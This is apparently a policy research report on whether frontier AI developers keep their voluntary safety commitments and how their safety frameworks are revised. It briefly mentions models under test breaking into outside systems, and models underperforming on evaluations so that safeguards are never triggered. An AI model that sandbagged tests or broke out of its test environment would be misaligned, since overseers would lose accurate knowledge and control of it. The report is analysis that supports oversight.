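Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found both deliberate and unplanned gaps between policy and practice. They conducted 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures developed these gaps in different ways and for different reasons. Some were faking it. They knew more than their stakeholders did, and managers exploited this when they saw an advantage in doing so. Others were muddling through. Their stakeholders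 wanted incompatible things, managers disagreed about how to interpret the situation, and the gap emerged from many uncoordinated local decisions.

None of these researchers studied frontier developers, but their explanations suggest different places to look for a gap between rules and practice, and different ways to reduce it.

| Explanation | Where the gap should be widest | What should narrow it |
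|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compliance | Where the law is vague and officials accept procedures as proof | Legal tests that examine results |
| Structural secrecy | Where many layers separate the people who see a danger from those who decide | Direct access for testers to decision-makers |
| Faking it | In duties that outsiders cannot observe | Inspection |
| Muddling through | Where demands conflict and managers disagree about them | Agreement among managers on priorities |

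Each explanation also has its own implications. If Edelman and Waldman are right, the legal standard itself should drift towards whatever companies already do. If structural secrecy is the cause, executives will be genuinely surprised by a failure, and the same gaps will appear in internal rules that no outsider asked for. If a company is only pretending to comply, we should expect it to perform its visible duties well and its hidden ones badly. If companies are muddling through, we should expect two teams in one company to read the same policy differently, and one of them may do more than it requires.

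From outside the company, all four explanations fit the *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity. Internal messages could help distinguish them. If they showed that the full warnings had reached the executives, structural secrecy would be a poor explanation. If they showed that a middle manager had cut the warnings to one reassuring line before passing them on, it would be hard to accuse the executives of faking.

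### What ethics staff describe

Interviews with employees give a partial view of how these mechanisms operate. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore overrepresent unusually frustrated people, or it may leave out those with the worst stories because they could not talk.

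Launch pressure was a bigger problem than open hostility. Product teams were mostly agreeable, but then said they had to get to launch. They often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would mean a delay. Performance targets were another obstacle. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by failing to slow harmful activity than by slowing it, but he never saw evidence that concrete while he worked there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of authority.

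Speaking up was therefore a personal risk. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups felt this pressure more.

Two details in the study look like structural secrecy. A director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can hardly influence products if the product managers don't know it exists.

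Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had compulsory reviews before release, and senior leaders there read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Even so, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixes, unlike measurements, can delay a launch or remove a feature. A scientist at a company with well-defined review procedures recalled being told before a major launch that release was three months away and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

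In another case, the ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a new generative AI product. The product team saw that functionality as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Product teams also did not give some auditors access to a version that matched what customers would use. Testing the version they were offered would have meant auditing a different system, so the only way to audit the product effectively was to write scripts that scraped data from it.

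Several participants said that their companies had known before release about faults that later dominated the news. Structural secrecy does not explain those cases well, since some of the people who knew worked on the product. The ethics staff lacked the power to insist, and several did not want it because they thought their job was to supply good analysis and let product managers make the final decision.

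Legal risk was the most effective argument staff had. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. This complicates a simple reading of Edelman, because here the law did change products. But it also narrowed the work, as some teams shifted from explaining models to users, or giving users more control over them, to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning that staff can get a problem fixed if it could lead to a lawsuit, harm a product's quality or cause a public relations crisis, but seldom otherwise.

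Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people in industry who work on AI. Before about 2023, a few enthusiasts improvised much of the work. Later studies describe specialist jobs, internal audits and routine documentation, which at some companies counts towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies, early and recent, report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. The formal structure has clearly grown, but it seems to have gained much less influence over decisions.

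The review has limits. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature mostly records what staff believe about their employers. Five of the nine reviewers are affiliated with Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but also have a stake in it. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers should study next. The existing interviews don't establish whether safety staff at those companies have more or less power than the ethics workers interviewed. They might have more, because their companies' published frameworks tie releases to test results, or they might have less, if competition leaves even less time before a launch.

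### When empty talk becomes binding

A promise that a company does not yet keep may still be useful. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that talking about an ideal can help to bring it about, because employees learn what to aim for and critics gain a standard to quote. If critics punished every gap between words and deeds, companies would learn to promise only what they already did. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on somebody remembering the promise. If the announcement satisfies the critics, it can take the place of action. The title of *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (2012), a paper on standards for corporate responsibility, describes the hopeful outcome, in which a company makes a moral claim for the sake of its image and then finds that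 it cannot easily back out.

Researchers have seen a few organisations close the gap between formal rules and practice, a process called recoupling. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new way of allocating public money while its managers kept using their own judgment. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new method, who also believed in it. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the method in practice. Jabbouri and colleagues infer from the case that the beliefs of powerful leaders affect how long such a gap lasts.

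If that mechanism works at AI companies, sincere safety staff who were hired for show could have real effects years later, provided they stay and are promoted. The reorganisations and departures that Ali and colleagues describe would prevent this, so it is worth tracking how long a developer's safety staff stay and whether any reach positions with a say over releases.

Tim Hallett observed a rougher kind of recoupling at an American urban elementary school between 1999 and 2001. The school had accepted the idea of accountability, but its teachers had kept considerable freedom in their classrooms. A new principal, backed by outside pressure for accountability, began to enforce the rules. Practice moved closer to policy, but the teachers no longer knew what good work was supposed to look like, and they fought back. This kind of enforcement needs someone with real authority and outside support.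 Even then, closing the policy–practice gap may expose a means–ends gap, because a school can enforce every rule without the children learning more.

In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics reviews at technology companies began as optional, and staff had to ask product teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory once teams were used to them and leaders supported them. Crises also helped. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for a high-risk period such as an election, and it led to a broader, lasting project. In both examples, someone had working methods before management was willing to require them.

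### Practice without a policy

Some organisations follow a practice without adopting a formal policy on it. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) argues that they may do this when outsiders can see the practice, because a policy would raise expectations and make the practice harder to change or abandon. Desai tested the idea on American police agencies and community policing, in which officers build relationships with local residents. Agencies that practised it more were also more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the connection was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures and needed flexibility.

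A frontier developer has similar reasons not to put its practices in writing. Suppose Larkfield tests every model for its ability to deceive its operators but leaves this test out of its framework. It can then drop the test before a hurried launch without breaking any promise. The incentive is stronger where the law holds a developer to its own framework, as SB 53 does for large developers, because a prosecutor could quote any sentence the developer adds. Enforcing written commitments could therefore make companies more reliable but also lead them to put less in their frameworks. Comparing the tests a developer reports for each new model with the tests its framework requires could help show whether this is happening. Outside pressure may not be enough to make developers write down the missing tests. Desai also expected powerful stakeholders to push police agencies to adopt formal policies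 as the practice became common, but he found no support for that.

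## Did companies keep their promises to governments?

Researchers have most closely examined eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had kept its promises. Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 to 83 per cent.

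### The White House commitments of 2023

The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on large problems such as climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), released the month Apple signed, called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

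The commitments include no test for whether a company has kept them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The researchers then searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks, and didn't count leaks or press reports.

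Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording, so another team could reasonably reach somewhat different totals.

| Company | Score (%) | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | July 2023 | Yes |
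| Anthropic | 80 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 67 | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53 | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43 | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37 | July 2023 | No |
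| Apple | 13 | July 2024 | No |

Adobe's figure is probably a misprint for 50, since the paper's averages match its individual scores only if one of the September signatories scored 13 points more than listed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but the individual scores it describes average 17.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The second-lowest average was for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities, at 34 per cent, with eight companies scoring zero.

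### What the scores measure

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public document that adequately showed the company had kept that part of its promise. With one exception, the companies had never promised to publish such documents. A company may guard its weights very well without saying so, partly because describing the defences would help a thief. The 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence that security is poor. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can publish something useful without revealing much.

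A zero on rewards for reporting vulnerabilities is stronger evidence that the company doesn't offer them. A reward can't attract reports if no outsider knows about it, so a company that offers one has every reason to advertise it.

Public reporting is the exception because the companies promised to publish, so a missing document is itself a broken promise, at least by the researchers' criteria. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of the seven reporting indicators because it did not adequately describe its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which companies also have a commercial reason to publish.

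Some points are also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Four of the 30 indicators concern the marking of AI-generated sound and images, and companies that don't make models for generating them got all four anyway. This added 13 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple's entire score. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, whether or not they told it anything about risks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

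The scores don't show whether the promises changed anything either. OpenAI had outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave before releasing it in March 2023, four months before promising the White House to do this kind of testing, so it would get the point for testing even without the promise. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare each company's practices before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. For future schemes, Wang and colleagues recommend the simpler step of having each company report after six months on what it has done about each commitment and what it changed.

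An earlier check relied on the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues report that *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. They had made progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. These results largely agree with those of the later check, which relied on published documents. That is somewhat reassuring, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

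### Early signers and Forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41. Even the September group had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

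These two findings are nearly the same, because the only companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the September average, which suggests that signing early didn't make the difference, though one company can't settle the matter. Forum members are also mostly larger and richer than the rest, and they have more staff to write documents. Membership also earned some points directly, since most of the seven companies credited with sharing information on risks got that credit because they belonged to the Forum.

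### The Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers each promised to publish a safety framework and hold back models that exceeded its risk thresholds. They and four developers that joined later were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The deadline made the promise much easier to check, and it seems to have prompted companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. They were probably responding to it, and the timing is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores.

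METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all among the twenty signatories. The eight signatories not on its list included Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. Some of the eight had less to cover in a framework. Inflection, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and was no longer competing to build the most capable models.

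xAI met the deadline only in a weak sense. It published a document marked as a draft, which covered future models and none that it was then developing, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the date had passed. xAI released its next flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published a finished framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit.

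In the last count before publication became a legal requirement, twelve of the twenty companies had kept their promise to publish a framework. SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, so companies that have done so since then may only be obeying the law. The count also doesn't show whether companies would keep the harder half of the promise, which is to hold back a model if necessary, since a company can publish a framework without ever having to do that.

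### Access for British testers

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute, set up to do this testing, had received little of the access it expected. Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before the full release of its Gemini models. OpenAI and Meta had allowed none, according to the newspaper's sources, and Anthropic had released its latest models in March without the institute testing them.

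The case against the companies is simple. Testing before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, and testing afterwards can't.

The companies' case was partly practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to implement, and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Company insiders also feared that other countries might demand the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that developers could not meet separate demands in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The companies could also point out that the Bletchley agreement had not settled how much access testers would get, or for how long.

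Companies did give governments some access to their models. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British and American institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together before its full release in December. The disagreement was mostly about means, and Pache and Santos expected disagreements of that kind to leave room for compromise. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with government, because each had signed a memorandum that let the American institute examine its models directly.

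### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. Google did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. That first card was short, and critics complained that it revealed little about tests for dangerous abilities. A fuller account followed.

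Google said that it makes experimental releases to gather feedback, and that it publishes a model's card when the model becomes generally available. It said it had already tested this model internally, including by trying to make it misbehave. In August, sixty British members of parliament signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments.

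The dispute depends on what counts as a release. In the White House commitments, companies promised a report for every significant new public release, while the Seoul text called for transparency but set no deadline. The label "experimental" describes how confident a developer is in its product, but the risk depends on who can use the model and what it can do. A model that anyone can open is public in the ordinary sense of the word. If the label were enough to postpone the report, a developer could postpone it indefinitely. However, Google did publish, and nobody has shown that the delay concealed a failed test.

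### The Joint Commitment

The newest promise to the American government is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed on 29 September 2026 after a series of incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four points. The internal controls apply during training as well as use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls before the external auditor does, and the board committee must make sure the company fixes any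 problems either finds.

The accord specifies who checks whom more precisely than the 2023 text does, but it requires less in other respects. Its four points don't require a company to hold back a model, whereas the Seoul promise did. The reports go to the board, not the public, so outsiders may have as much trouble scoring compliance as they had scoring the security of model weights. The accord carries no penalties, so Trump's phrase "morally binding" is fairly accurate.

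The signatories did not present the joint commitment as complete. Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", Rugaber and colleagues report. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

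The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
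| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The Seoul experience suggests that deadlines help, but these are mostly deadlines for starting work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone has examined a model. The board review has the weakest wording. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, but "committed to" having the minimum standards in place.

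So far, little distinguishes the six companies. All of them took part in the December meeting and accepted the same dates. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Making another promise doesn't show that they have kept the previous one. OpenAI's halted rollout is a more substantial act, but it came the day before the accord, so signing can't have caused it. On the day of the signing, its chief executive Sam Altman said that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Giving up a training run would be a real sacrifice, and it would be good evidence if OpenAI said which run it had given up and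 why.

### Coding the answers

The table applies the test from the section on Oliver's typology to the acts described above.

| Promise | Observed act | Type |
|---|---|---|
| White House 2023, public reporting | OpenAI leaves two required topics out of its reports | Avoidance, by Wang and colleagues' criteria |
| White House 2023, model weights | Eleven companies publish no adequate evidence | Conduct unknown |
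| Testing before release, 2023 | Google DeepMind gives partial access; Anthropic discusses terms | Compromise |
| Testing before release, 2023 | Meta publicly objects to answering to every country | Defiance |
| Seoul, publishing a framework | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish by the deadline | Acquiescence |
| Seoul, publishing a framework | xAI publishes a partial draft in February 2025 | Compromise |
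| Seoul, publishing a framework | xAI misses its own date, and still publishes nothing for three months after critics point this out | Avoidance, then defiance |
| Reports on new models | Google publishes its card 22 days late and defends the delay | Compromise |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies sign and accept dates | Promised, conduct unknown |
| Joint Commitment | Zuckerberg drafts and circulates the text | Manipulation |

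Two of these labels are uncertain. xAI's silence counts as defiance only because it continued after public notice, and a shortage of staff may have caused it. Google's label depends on counting the experimental version as a public release. If it wasn't one, Google published early and its label should be acquiescence.

Zuckerberg's act counts as manipulation because he helped write the rule. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that he discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. The head of one regulated company therefore wrote much of the promise that the government accepted from all six. Classifying this as manipulation doesn't establish whether the text is weaker than it would otherwise have been.

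Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Neither company has a code for it. Openly refusing to sign would count as defiance, but if nobody asked them to sign, they had no demand to answer.

The six signatories' codes will probably be the first to change, on 1 January 2027. A company that can show a signed contract with an independent auditor will have acquiesced to that part of the accord. One that admits it needs another month will have compromised, and one that says nothing will have avoided it. If a company names its auditor but does not disclose what the auditor may see, the code for the hiring will be acquiescence, and the code for the audit will stay at "conduct unknown".

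## What do companies' own safety frameworks commit them to, and how do they change?

The promise that companies made at Seoul let them decide most of the details themselves. Each company chose its own risk thresholds and published them in its safety framework. The framework sets out what the company has specifically promised, and the company can revise it.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks rest on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company takes precautions it chose in advance. A framework of this kind has five main parts.

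| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Which dangers the company looks for | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research |
| Thresholds | Which abilities call for more protection | OpenAI: meaningful help for novices in making a known biological threat |
| Evaluations | How and when the company tests a model | Naver, in 2024: every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
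| Safeguards | What the company does once a model crosses a threshold | Google DeepMind: stronger protection of the weights against theft |
| Governance | Who decides, and who can object | G42: a board that includes the top lawyer and the head of technology risk |

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tests its models for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in one of them, OpenAI promises not to release it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI promises to halt its development until the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not specify how small the risks must be. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can reverse their decision.

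Not every framework has all these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine define dangerous capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a model could underperform in a test and never trigger the safeguards.

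Thresholds also differ in ways that make companies hard to compare. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that gave the same help as a rival's existing model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a company with weaker or less verifiable thresholds puts pressure on the others to match them, and proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it.

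### "Will" and "may"

A single verb can decide whether anyone can catch a broken promise. If a company writes that outside experts "will" test every model, one untested model breaks the promise. If it writes that it "may consider" outside tests, it keeps its word whatever it does. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, ranks the wording of promises on four levels, from firmest to weakest:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of practice such as "we test"
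2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Some companies have weakened their commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compare successive versions of the frameworks from Google DeepMind and xAI. DeepMind first wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted versions of its publications.

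A firm verb does little to bind a company if the condition attached to it is vague. "We will not release a model until its risks are acceptable" is on the top level of the ladder, but nobody can show that a company broke this promise unless the company has defined "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

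### How the frameworks score

That figure comes from a broader assessment by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues marked the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each category. They gave each company between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with lower marks for discretionary wording. The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

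| Area | Median (%) | Best company (%) | Best marks combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | OpenAI, 32 | 47 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 | OpenAI, 28 | 39 |
| Treating risks | 21 | Anthropic, 41 | 54 |
| Governance | 20 | Anthropic, 49 | 75 |
| Overall | 18 | Anthropic, 34 | 54 |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion, with the usual weights. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median, so a typical company could triple its score by making promises that other companies have already made.

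The gap is widest in governance. Other industries have long had board risk committees and internal auditors, and the researchers suspect that AI companies haven't adopted these existing practices. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet.

However, the 54 per cent reflects what companies have been willing to write, and doesn't show that one company could do it all. Sixteen of the 65 best marks belong to companies outside the five leading developers. These companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third and supplied several of the best marks. The researchers disclose this, but it gives them a stake in one of the documents they graded.

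The scores also measure the quality of companies' documents rather than their conduct. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the wider evidence that other raters use, such as safety research and model cards. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results.

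They conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at letting outsiders hold it to account. Discretionary wording such as "we may" leaves a regulator little to verify and is hard for a company to violate. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later, so nobody can judge them in advance. Few frameworks provide for independent checks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These features may suit a company that is still finding out which tests work, but they make the frameworks poor legal standards.

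This conclusion is well supported on accountability, since outsiders have only the text to go on, but there is much less evidence that the frameworks help companies learn. The researchers read the documents but did not observe whether anyone inside the companies used them to improve a test or change a decision.

### Measuring silent revision

If frameworks record what companies learn, companies should be able to explain what they changed. To test how well they do this, Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without a new version number, along with each company's account of every revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

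For each commitment, Zhu looked for the corresponding passage in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments that had no counterpart in the earlier version counted as additions. Zhu treated a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong didn't count as material.

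The next step was to read only the company's account, such as a changelog or a blog post, and give each material change one of three codes:

- Announced: the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- Partially announced: the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- Silent: the account doesn't mention even the group.

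The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form, which treat partial announcements differently:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision of February 2026, from version 2.2 to 3.0, shows how the calculation works. In it, the company gave up its promise to pause on its own if necessary. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67 per cent, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31 per cent. Anthropic's explanation of the revision ran to about 14,000 words but did not disclose that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

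Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. These eight contained 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64 per cent and a lenient rate of 30 per cent. The strict rate ranged from 48 per cent for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86 per cent for Microsoft's February 2026 revision. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so their rate is undefined.

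These examples from Zhu's data illustrate the codes:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discusses improvements every six months | Does so at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
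| Google DeepMind | Threshold: AI progress speeds up, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Threshold: it speeds up "from historical rates" | Says it "sharpened" its definitions | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continues to give researchers and governments access | Allows outside evaluation at its own discretion | Does not mention the change | Silent |
| xAI | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK | No figure | None | No account |

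The study looked only at whether companies announced these changes, not how much they mattered. Meta's fully announced change may matter more for safety than all the others in the table. But unannounced changes can also be large. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number and deleted the words "match or" from its scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

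Longer accounts were hardly more complete. Companies that listed more separate items tended to omit less, though eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate. A redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit, works better. Among these developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions but not for the largest. Its policy page, last updated in December 2026, has redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the latest changes, with separate headings for the new thresholds on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons.

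A redline shows every edit but doesn't show which ones matter. Zhu therefore proposes legally requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, but a company can give good reasons for a revision without saying which promises changed. Readers also need the old text to check a company's account of its changes. Anthropic published a changelog for a separate compliance document but withdrew the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

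### How firm are the figures?

No human coded the data independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude performed all the reliability checks. Two of these models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study and accounts for 165 of the 392 changes.

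Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. The strict rate for the sample was 52 and 55 per cent in the two models' codes and 58 per cent in the final codes, so it seems fairly safe to say that companies fail to identify about half of their changes or more. The lenient rate is less certain, because it fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate also falls to 49 per cent when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment.

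Nobody has calculated the same rate for another industry. Banks and airlines may explain their policy changes just as badly, in which case the problem would not be specific to AI companies.

### Weaker promises, quieter announcements

When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of these changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the new commitments are included, weakenings make up 48 per cent of all material changes. The count also gives every change the same weight, whether a company drops a regular discussion or a ban on release. Changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as weakenings, and without them the 75 per cent figure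 falls to 70 per cent.

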